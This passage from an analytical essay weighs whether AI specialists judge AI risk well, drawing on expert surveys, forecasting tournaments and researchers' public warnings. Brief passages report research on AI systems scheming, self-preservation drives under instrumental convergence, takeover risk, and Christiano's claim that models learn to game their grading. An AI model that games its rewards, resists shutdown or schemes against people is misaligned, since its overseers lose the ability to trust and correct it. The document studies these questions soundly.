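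Yudkowsky supports this with cases from other fields. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and the two flew in 1903. Yudkowsky also says that Fermi was 90 percent confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible.

The nuclear case is weaker than it sounds. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard says that Fermi had thought of the chain reaction independently and had already discussed it at a private meeting in Washington. Szilard had given up on the idea in December 1938 and tried to withdraw his patent, weeks before he heard about fission. A single ten percent estimate isn't a mistake just because the event happens, since one in ten such events should. The later version in *If Anyone Builds It* omits the discovery of fission, which came between Szilard's idea in 1933 and Fermi's "Nuts!" *If Anyone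 Builds It* also says that Fermi lost the argument over secrecy, but by Szilard's account the physicists published their results in 1939, as Fermi wanted.

Yudkowsky's general point doesn't depend on the Fermi example. He accepts that people who said "decades away" were often right, but argues that they would have said the same thing two years before the breakthrough. In terms of the table, their statement is about equally likely whether the breakthrough is near or far, so it is almost no evidence of either. He doesn't claim that it shows AI is near. He thinks almost nobody, including outsiders, can predict such breakthroughs more than a year or two ahead.

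In *Why do some AI researchers dismiss the potential risks to humanity?* (*New Scientist*, 2023; printed as *Facing AI extinction*), AI researcher David Krueger recalls assuming before 2012 that researchers must have good reasons not to worry about extinction. After ten years in the field, he believes the main reasons are cultural and historical. In his account, earlier waves of excitement had ended in disappointment, so researchers stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and worked on narrower tasks. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers dismissed them as ignorant, though many of these researchers had not read the arguments.

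The habit Krueger describes resembles the filters that Henderson and Clark found in engineering firms. Ignoring talk about human-level AI saved researchers time for decades but became a problem once the field changed. This is one person's impression, but he had once taken his colleagues' calm as evidence of safety, and he changed his mind after learning the reason for it.

These explanations predict different things. If conflicts of interest are the cause, specialists should express less worry in public than in anonymous surveys. If past disappointments are the cause, researchers who joined after 2012 should worry more than older colleagues. If specialists simply haven't studied the question, reading about it should change some of their minds.

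### What practitioners reply

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has built commercial robots, defends insiders most directly. In a 2017 interview reposted as *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017), he said that prominent people who warn about AI, such as the physicist Stephen Hawking, don't work in it, while those who do "know how hard it is to get anything to actually work". Brooks (2017) also described the fears as hysteria in an essay.

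Experience like Brooks's was a good guide to driverless cars, which took much longer than many enthusiasts expected. But he was describing how hard it was to build things with the tools of 2017, and Yudkowsky thinks that kind of evidence is unreliable. Some insiders also raised concerns about AI, and Russell names Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky among them, all pioneers of computing or AI.

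Brooks also argues that dangerous machines won't arrive without warning, because less intelligent and merely annoying ones will come first. Schneier (2023), in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, quotes this with approval and expects people to see new security risks long before they arrive. This argument depends on AI improving gradually (a "soft takeoff") and on people acting on the warnings. Before the Challenger disaster, NASA and Thiokol had years of warning from damaged O-rings but came to treat the damage as normal.

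Another computer scientist, Michael Littman, compared early work on AI safety to designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars. He made this argument in 2015, and it is weaker now that researchers can test safety methods on capable systems.

Practitioners can also point out that people forget outsiders' mistakes. Musk's prediction that human-level AI would arrive within a few years of 2014 was wrong, and so far, so is the idea that blockchain threatens accountants. But insiders have made similar mistakes. The scientists who organized a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College hoped that ten people could make significant progress toward human-level AI in two months. If AI specialists have often expected too much of their technology, it is hard to call them blind to its power, though they could still overlook its dangers.

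*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the fullest case for calm. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because new methods have to be turned into useful products, and then people and organizations have to change how they work. American factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years, until their owners redesigned them around it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but workers used it for at most 3.5 percent of their working hours.

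Narayanan and Kapoor think safety slows this process further. A program can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers couldn't let them learn by crashing. They also observe that Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, did better than its more aggressive rivals Cruise and Uber. They conclude that markets and regulators often punish carelessness.

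They say this argument holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, so recent progress in AI doesn't refute it. But it assumes that most of the risk comes from using AI widely rather than from developing it. If a system caused a catastrophe inside the company that built it, the time customers need to reorganize their offices would not delay the harm. The essay also leaves out military AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor are specialists who have considered the question and remain calm. They also reverse the "wrong experts" argument by arguing that how quickly society adopts a technology is a question for historians and economists, which neither the people who build AI nor those who study its dangers are trained to answer. Narayanan and Kapoor say the AI community consistently overestimates real-world impact because it relies on test scores. They do concede to critics of the field that it has a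 history of crowding around popular ideas and that it neglected neural networks, the basis of today's systems, for decades.

### The same argument against AI safety researchers

Any argument that specialists' training, friends and income distort their judgment also applies to AI safety researchers. *Transformer* describes their community as small and concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, with members who often work, live and socialize together. Much of the community's money comes from a few donors with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as one of its main concerns. The largest donor *Transformer* names, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024 and is also the publication's main funder.

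Many of these researchers publish on their own websites rather than in journals, partly because peer review is slow. This makes people who don't share their assumptions less likely to check their work. Academic language researchers complain that newcomers from the safety community rediscover existing methods. *Transformer* also cites a paper that compares studies of whether AI systems scheme against people to the ape-language research of fifty years ago, when scientists who wanted apes to talk read too much into their signs. The critics in that paper take the risk seriously and want stricter experiments.

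Safety researchers also have a conflict of interest, since their funding depends on other people believing in the danger. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that humanity would be better off if researchers lost their jobs because safety turned out to be easy. That is no doubt true, but it doesn't prevent researchers from being biased, just as wanting to cure diseases doesn't prevent bias in AI developers.

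Self-selection is probably a bigger problem than money. Most people who spend their careers on AI risk were worried before they started, and would probably be worried whether or not the danger was real. In the table, learning that such a researcher is worried raises the chance of danger only from 20 to 21 percent. It would be much stronger evidence if a researcher who took the job because of the danger stopped believing in it, or if an AI developer became worried despite strong reasons not to.

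## What AI specialists say about danger: surveys and public warnings

The argument that expertise blinds AI specialists to danger rests on the assumption that they are unworried. That was true of some of the field's leaders in 2009. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had asked a panel of prominent researchers to consider the long-term future of AI, and they met at Asilomar, where the molecular biologists had met in 1975. In a report that August, the panel expressed skepticism about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems quickly design ever better ones, and about people losing control of AI on a large scale. Some members wanted to explain to the public the reasons for "the overall comfort of scientists in this realm", though the panel also recommended research on how to verify the behavior of complex systems.

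A joint statement by invited researchers can't show how many of their colleagues agree, or how strongly. Later surveys of individual researchers have found rather different views.

### What 2,778 researchers answered

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. Of about 18,500 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15 percent) responded. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and each respondent could claim $50.

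All respondents estimated the chance that AI better than people at every task would turn out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each also received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
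| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| The same, because people can't control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

Between 38 and 51 percent of these specialists gave a probability of at least 10 percent, the figure Fermi had called remote. Although 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 70 percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49 percent in 2016. The median for an extremely bad outcome was also 5 percent in 2016, so the field was concerned long before ChatGPT and the headlines about AI danger.

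About 55 percent of the same researchers said that concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research, either "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Since 58 percent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, at least about one researcher in eight must hold both views. If asked only whether the public should calm down, these researchers might say yes without mentioning that they put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more.

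### How far to trust the numbers

The answers to the extinction questions are inconsistent. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI for any reason, yet the researchers who saw the narrower question gave higher estimates on average. With groups this large, a difference of that size would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. Naming a cause probably made the danger easier to imagine.

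Ezra Karger and colleagues found a much larger effect among college graduates in 2023. When the graduates first saw the odds of other unlikely events, such as death by lightning, their estimates of the risk from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written in 2025 to defend the survey, Katja Grace argues that the effect is unlikely to apply to AI researchers. Her reasons are that someone who means one in a million would more naturally enter 0 or 1 percent than 5, and that researchers who had thought hard about the subject gave somewhat higher numbers than the rest. Both points are reasonable, but the safest reading is that most specialists don't consider the risk negligible and that the exact figure of 5 percent means little.

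People who worry about AI may also be more likely to answer surveys about it. This objection is easier to answer. Among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median chance of extinction or disempowerment was still 5 percent. Only about a tenth of respondents called the subject a particular interest. Open Philanthropy, the safety funder now called Coefficient Giving, paid for the survey, but that doesn't explain why researchers who had thought little about the subject gave the same median estimate.

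The forecasts of dates depended even more on wording. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that they could do every *occupation* by 2116. A job consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Respondents also expected machines to master every task in 17 years when asked to name a year for a given probability, but in 34 years when asked to name a probability for a given year.

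The AI researchers surveyed by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues expected their own work to be automated later than most. Of the 45 milestones charted in the journal version, full automation of the AI researcher's job is among the eight latest, as is full automation of the surgeon's. Respondents expected the jobs of truck drivers and shop assistants to be automated much sooner. They gave an AI system a 50% chance of carrying out a machine-learning study and writing a good paper about it by 2042, and many of their dates already look far too late. When asked which occupation would be among the last to be automated, they most often named a job in computing or mathematics.

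This is the closest parallel in the surveys to Yampolskiy's Uber driver. *Why AI experts' jobs are always decades from being automated* (Hoskins, 2023) attributes the late dates experts give for automating their own jobs to wounded pride. If AI improves mainly because companies build bigger versions of the same design, the clever alternatives that academics built their careers on become irrelevant, and Hoskins thinks they don't want to admit it. Another explanation is that people know the difficulties of their own job in detail and those of other jobs only in outline, so a surgeon might make the same mistake about surgery. Hoskins also points out that most academics could not test the companies' newest systems, in which case they lacked information rather than flexibility.

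Grace led another round of the survey in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts still described the results as coming soon. The published answers are therefore three years old, and opinions may have changed a lot since then.

### Veterans and company researchers

If specialists are calm because of rigidity, or because of the old disappointments that Krueger blames, veterans should be the least worried. They were slightly less worried than others in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Of all respondents, 57.8 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 51.4 percent of those with ten or more years in their current field and 48 percent of those with twenty or more.

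Other measures of seniority show a smaller decline. The share was 54.7 percent among people who had started their doctorates by 2003 and 56.3 percent among those with more than 10,000 citations. A ten-point gap is some evidence of entrenchment, but nearly half of the most experienced group still saw a substantial risk. Age and experience are also correlated here, as they were in Tomasik's chart.

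There was even less evidence that conflicts of interest affected the answers. Respondents in industry and in universities gave the same median chance of extinction, 5 percent. Because the survey was anonymous, this suggests that working for a company doesn't much change what researchers privately believe, but it doesn't show what they would say in public. Company researchers were also less likely than academics to respond, and those with the most at stake may have been among those who didn't.

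### Specialists who haven't read the arguments

Some specialists may be calm about AI because they haven't studied its dangers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, mostly academics. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. About 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent thought that people generally overstate those risks, and 42 percent thought human-level scientific AI was too far away to be worth worrying about.

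Field also asked about terms from AI safety research, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. The abstract reports that 21 percent had heard of it, but the detailed results show that this is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 16 percent knew a little about it, and 63 percent had never heard of it or had heard only the name.

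The people who knew least about instrumental convergence were the most likely to say that the risks were overstated. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. This would support the claim that AI experts are the "wrong experts", but the correlation has at least three possible explanations:

- Reading about the dangers makes people worry.
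- People who already worry go looking for things to read, and people who consider the subject silly don't.
- Something else produces both. A job in AI safety, for instance, attracts worried people and then teaches them the vocabulary.

The third explanation could account for much of the result by itself. The sample included a handful of safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship program that supported the study. Their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics. The overall correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in opinion. A few people who are extreme on both measures can produce a correlation of that size.

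About half of Field's respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control. This is roughly the thesis of instrumental convergence, so many of them had accepted the idea without knowing the term.

An experiment can separate these explanations, and Field included one. He randomly assigned respondents one of four short texts: an excerpt by Russell on the dangers, a warning about technology in general, a vivid scenario of the near future, or a magazine article that did not mention extinction. If unfamiliarity causes calm, the first three should have raised concern. Opinions moved slightly in that direction, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large change. A few pages may also be too little to change a settled view. Settling the question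 would take a larger version of the same experiment.

### What worries researchers most

A survey by University College London seems at first to contradict Grace's. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the answers by hand. Deliberate misuse was the most common answer, at 10.6 percent, followed by careless misuse, misinformation and job losses. Only 3.4 percent named existential risk, meaning a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction.

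The two results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10 percent and still name misinformation, which is already happening, as the greatest worry. The 3 percent figure also depends on how the answers are categorized. Another 4 percent of answers were about aligning AI with human values or controlling it, and 1 percent were about people losing their power to AI. Karanam, who coded most of the answers, writes that the 3 percent figure "doesn't tell the full story", although she too concludes that such fears are a small part of respondents' worries.

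O'Donovan and colleagues object to Grace's whole approach. They argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, hides their uncertainty and disagreement, and leaves no room for other ideas of what the risks might be. AI Impacts replies that policymakers already act on guesses about the future, so they may as well hear informed ones. The objection has force if someone uses the 5 percent as a forecast, but much less if the question is only whether specialists are unworried, because even a bad guess shows what a person believes.

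AI Impacts in turn criticizes the London survey for its low response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 responses they analyzed came from 4.3 percent of the people they invited.

The London researchers also draw on an idea from the sociology of technology that is nearly the opposite of Yampolskiy's. In this view, people closest to a technology know its flaws, so they should be less sure of it than people one step removed, such as managers and users. O'Donovan and colleagues believe their results support this. The variety of the answers is consistent with the idea, but they compared researchers only with the general public, not with managers or users, and the public was less impressed than the researchers were.

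### Specialists and the public

In the London survey, 9 percent of researchers thought the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, compared with 28 percent of the public in an official British survey from 2023. Fewer than 1 percent of researchers, but 36 percent of the public, could see no positive effect on people's lives. The two groups mostly agreed about harms, and both put disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime at the top.

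American results are similar. In April 2025 the Pew Research Center compared about 5,400 adults with 1,013 AI experts, whom it found through conference programs.

| Opinion | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| Worry more that government will regulate AI too little than too much | 56% | 58% |

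By these measures, specialists are calmer about AI than other people, as we would expect if they were slow to see its risks. But most of the difference is in how the two groups view the benefits. Specialists were far more hopeful about jobs, for example, while both groups wanted regulation about equally. Luye Bao and colleagues reported in 2025 that 41 percent of AI scientists expected both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21 percent of the public. Someone who expects both can honestly answer "more excited than concerned" and still take the dangers seriously.

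The public's greater concern does not show that outsiders have noticed something specialists missed, either. A person who fears losing a job to AI would give Pew the same answer as a person who fears extinction. Outsiders who choose to attend an event on the subject can be far more alarmed than specialists about extinction in particular. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience surveyed before the event put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at about 50 percent on average. The organizers had adapted the question from Grace's survey, where the mean was 16 percent. The audience's higher figure reflects who chose to attend, so it is a poor measure of what outsiders in general think.

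### Hinton and Bengio

The best-known insiders to change their minds are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for their work on neural networks. Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. He told *The New York Times* that he had thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". He said he changed his mind mainly because the latest language models were better than he had expected, and because he had come to believe that digital systems have an advantage over brains, since many copies of one model can share what each learns.

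Bengio told the US Senate in July 2023 that he, too, had expected human-level AI to take decades or even a century, but now thought it might take two decades or only a few years. That year he put the probability that AI "turns out catastrophic" at 20 percent, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). He has since said in interviews that he came across the warnings years earlier but didn't take them seriously enough, partly because he wanted to feel good about his work.

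Hinton's and Bengio's worry is strong evidence because both men had built their reputations on AI. But they describe different mistakes. Hinton understood that smarter machines might be dangerous but misjudged when they would come, much as Blockbuster misjudged the path Netflix would take. Bengio describes something closer to avoiding the subject. Both gave these explanations after the fact, and people don't always know why they failed to worry about something.

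Yann LeCun, the third winner of the prize, has much the same expertise and saw the same progress, but in 2023 he put the risk at less than 1 percent. The disagreement among the three suggests that deep knowledge of neural networks does not determine what people think of the danger.

### The warnings of 2026

By 2026 employees of AI companies were also giving such warnings. In July more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" AI development once AI systems do much of the work. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety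 reports, also left his company, whose culture he called "broken" (Digital Market Reports, October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

Coxon's resignation prompted others to put numbers on the risk. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) includes several of these estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, though he considered current models low-risk. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 percent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if nobody regulates or slows AI. These estimates rest on different assumptions, so averaging them would be meaningless.

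In November Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. According to Forbes Australia, his reason was that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and they are learning to game the grading. Christiano gave this warning despite expecting gradual progress; Tomasik's chart lists him among the people who thought a sudden jump unlikely.

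Most of this group worked on safety and had worried about AI for years, so their concern adds less evidence than Hinton's did. The new element is how soon they expect trouble. The letter may be better evidence, because many AI company employees own shares that could lose value in a slowdown. However, safety staff were probably more likely to sign it than their colleagues, and the companies employ many times more people than the 1,100 who signed. Coxon and Robinson complained mainly about their employers' conduct, so their departures resemble the Challenger case more than a failure to see risks.

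### Blindness or delay

The surveys and warnings refute the claim that AI specialists as a group see no danger, but they do not rule out the weaker claim that specialists see it late. The AAAI panel was unworried in 2009, and Hinton and Bengio changed their minds in 2023, well after Yudkowsky and Bostrom had warned of the danger.

Showing that expertise caused the delay would require evidence that comparable people without it saw the risk sooner. Yudkowsky and Bostrom are a poor comparison because people remember them for being early. Most outsiders had no opinion on the subject in 2009. Some specialists, including Russell, were also early, and by 2016 the typical researcher in Grace's survey already gave an extremely bad outcome a 5 percent chance.

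Within about six months of ChatGPT's release, Hinton and Bengio gave up opinions they had held for decades. Entrenched experts would be expected to explain away evidence against their view, as Kasper's engineers did with Canon's machine. Hinton and Bengio look more like people who had been waiting for evidence, although Bengio's admission suggests that he could have found some of it sooner.

The cause of the delay makes little difference to anyone deciding when to take precautions. A government that decided in 2009 to act once the field's most eminent researchers were worried would have waited fourteen years. If Christiano is right about the next three years, that wait would have used up most of the time available.

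## Scored forecasts: AI specialists against generalists and outsiders

To find out whether AI specialists judge AI better than other people do, researchers have to collect forecasts from both groups and score them once the forecast dates have passed. Surveys can't show this because they only record what specialists believe.

### Tetlock's political experts

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, which raised the question of what "expert" meant (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Over about twenty years, he collected more than 82,000 probability estimates from 284 people whose job was to comment or advise on political and economic trends. A typical question had three possible answers, for example that a country's defense spending would rise, fall or stay about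 the same. Participants answered questions about their own specialty and about regions they knew only as well-read outsiders, so Tetlock could compare their forecasts inside and outside their specialty.

*Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reported that specialists were hardly more accurate than well-read outsiders. Knowledge improved forecasts up to roughly the level of an attentive newspaper reader but added little beyond that. Simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, did better than most participants.

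How people thought affected their accuracy more than how much they knew. Tetlock called people who explained events with one big idea "hedgehogs" and people who drew on many ideas "foxes", and the foxes were more accurate. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions within their own specialty, perhaps because extra knowledge helped them argue for what they already believed. This looks like cognitive entrenchment, but only among hedgehogs, since foxes became slightly more accurate when they knew more.

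People often reduce the study to a joke that experts are no better than a dart-throwing chimpanzee, meaning a forecaster who gives each of the three outcomes a probability of one-third. Tetlock later pointed out that the average hides the people who beat the chimpanzee, and that experts did best on questions about the coming year, with accuracy sinking toward chance only for events three to five years away. The outsiders in the comparison were also professionals with advanced training. Berkeley undergraduates who answered similar questions after a short briefing did much worse.

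The study therefore shows that a specialist in Soviet politics had little advantage over a well-informed specialist in another subject. Specialists may have a larger advantage in a technical field, where an outsider learns less from the newspapers.

### The tournament on existential risk

Tetlock and his collaborators later ran forecasting tournaments for a US intelligence research agency and called the most accurate 2 percent of participants "superforecasters". According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, some people have since earned the title in public tournaments run by the company Good Judgment. Superforecasters are generalists, so on most questions about AI they are outsiders with a good forecasting record on other subjects.

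In 2022 the institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on threats to humanity for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) describes the stages. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in groups of only superforecasters or only experts. The organizers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group and had them argue. Finally, participants saw what other groups had written and could revise their forecasts again.

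About 30 of the experts specialized in AI. The table gives the median answers reported by Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
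| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' probability of catastrophe by 2100 was about six times the superforecasters', and their probability of extinction was about eight times as high. If closeness to AI made people complacent, the experts' estimates should have been lower. Experts were also more worried about pandemics. Clancy reports that they gave a genetically engineered pathogen a 10.25 percent chance of killing more than 1 percent of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, while superforecasters gave it 4 percent.

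### Why nobody changed their mind

The tournament ran from June through October, and the institute paid bonuses for persuasive arguments. Even so, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much.

Judging by Hadshar's figures, disagreement about when advanced AI would arrive seems to explain only a small part of the gap between the two groups. After the tournament, 78 superforecasters and about two dozen AI experts estimated the chance of extinction by 2100, assuming that AI able to substitute fully for human labor arrives by 2070. Among these respondents, the assumption raised the superforecasters' median from 0.225 to 1 percent and the experts' from 2 to 6 percent. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it.

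They also disagreed about whether such an AI could or would kill nearly everyone. Skeptics argued that the logistics would be extremely hard, that millions of people live in remote places, and that people would defend themselves. Worried forecasters replied that an AI could use engineered diseases or weapons nobody has invented yet, and that it might need to succeed only once. None of these arguments implies a specific probability, so a skeptic and a worried forecaster can find them all plausible and still give very different estimates.

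Few near-term events could settle the matter either. A participant in the online discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes the full report as finding that the forecasters most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly often on 45 shorter-run indicators. If both groups expect similar things over the next few years, neither has to worry that events will soon prove it wrong. Karger and colleagues think this freed participants to look for evidence that confirmed what they already believed. They note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the distant future and overestimated how worried others were.

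The format may have made things worse. Participants argued in written comments, and one recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Among the experts, 51 percent dropped out, compared with 19 percent of superforecasters.

The organizers tried to score the long-range forecasts before the outcomes were known by rewarding participants for predicting what other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. Participants who did this well gave lower estimates of risk. The five AI experts with the best scores gave a median estimate of 0.24 percent for extinction by 2100, compared with 3 percent for AI experts as a whole. But five people is a small sample, and superforecasters scored well mainly because they predicted other superforecasters, whose habits many of them know. Being good at predicting a group's opinion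 also doesn't show that someone can tell whether the group is right.

### The first results

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a check of the 38 questions (out of 172) whose answers were known by then. Superforecasters did clearly worse on four questions about AI. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome.

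| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Dividing the experts' probability for each outcome by the superforecasters' and multiplying the four ratios gives about 65. If the questions were independent, someone who had trusted both groups equally would now favor the experts by 65 to 1. But the same surge in language models decided all four questions, so the experts had really made one better judgment. Even they gave each outcome less than a 50% chance.

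The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected more of the technology than the superforecasters did, so they were more accurate on AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate on climate technology, where it was slow. With only two fields to compare, it is hard to tell whether the AI experts understood something the superforecasters had missed or were just as optimistic as the climate experts and happened to be right.

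Over all 38 questions, the groups were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be chance. Both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public. But the typical participant was no more accurate than a forecast of no change or one that extended the current trend, much as Tetlock had found with political experts.

The institute had hoped that people's accuracy on near-term forecasts would show whose views of the distant future to trust. It found essentially no correlation between that accuracy and how dangerous people thought AI was.

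### Worried people who become experts

The experts' estimates may be higher because people who already fear a risk are more likely to study it, rather than because of what experts learn. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 students, 100 fear some danger. If half of the fearful students and 2 percent of the others decide to study it, 50 of the 68 new specialists will be fearful. That is about three-quarters, compared with a tenth of all students, even though studying the danger has changed nobody's mind.

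The tournament had signs of this. About 42 percent of its experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, who tend to worry about AI, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. Experts also had to spend many unpaid or poorly paid hours arguing about human extinction, which probably appealed most to people who already took the risk seriously. Superforecasters were used to putting in such hours.

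Selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The typical researcher in Grace's survey, who had no special interest in the subject, gave extinction or permanent disempowerment a 5 percent chance. That is higher than the tournament experts' 3 percent, though the survey question covered more outcomes. Selection also lowers estimates among people who build AI, because someone who expects AI to do great harm is less likely to want a career making it more capable.

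Superforecasters were also selected, mostly for their accuracy on political and economic questions about the next year or two. Dramatic change is rare on such questions, so forecasters who habitually bet against it score well. The same habit would make them less accurate in a field that changes dramatically.

To measure selection properly, researchers would need to record what people think of a danger before they specialize and again several years later. The tournament can't separate the two effects because its experts had already specialized when it began.

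### The expert panel

In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year study that regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with members of the public and 60 superforecasters. Because the same people answer repeatedly, the study can show who changes their mind.

Some of the early questions were hard to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to estimate what share of their panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The average answer was 23 percent, which *Introducing LEAP* originally reported as the average expert's probability of rapid progress by 2030. But a person who was certain that progress would be moderate, and expected a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid", would have given nearly the same answer. The institute corrected the post after a reader noticed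 the error.

On several other questions, AI has already progressed faster than experts forecast. At the end of 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 33 percent of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 60 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026, probably earlier than most of the experts expected.

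By the spring of 2026, superforecasters no longer expected slower AI progress than experts did. Both groups rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than experts did and nine years earlier than the public did.

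This could mean that generalists revise their opinions more readily, as Tetlock's foxes did, or only that the superforecasters' earlier forecasts needed a larger correction. Both groups still underestimated the pace of AI progress. They expected AI to manage tasks of about three and a half hours, with 80 percent success, by the end of 2026. The testing organization METR published a result of three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

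### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) checked 18 months of predictions from a wider range of people in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and developments they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

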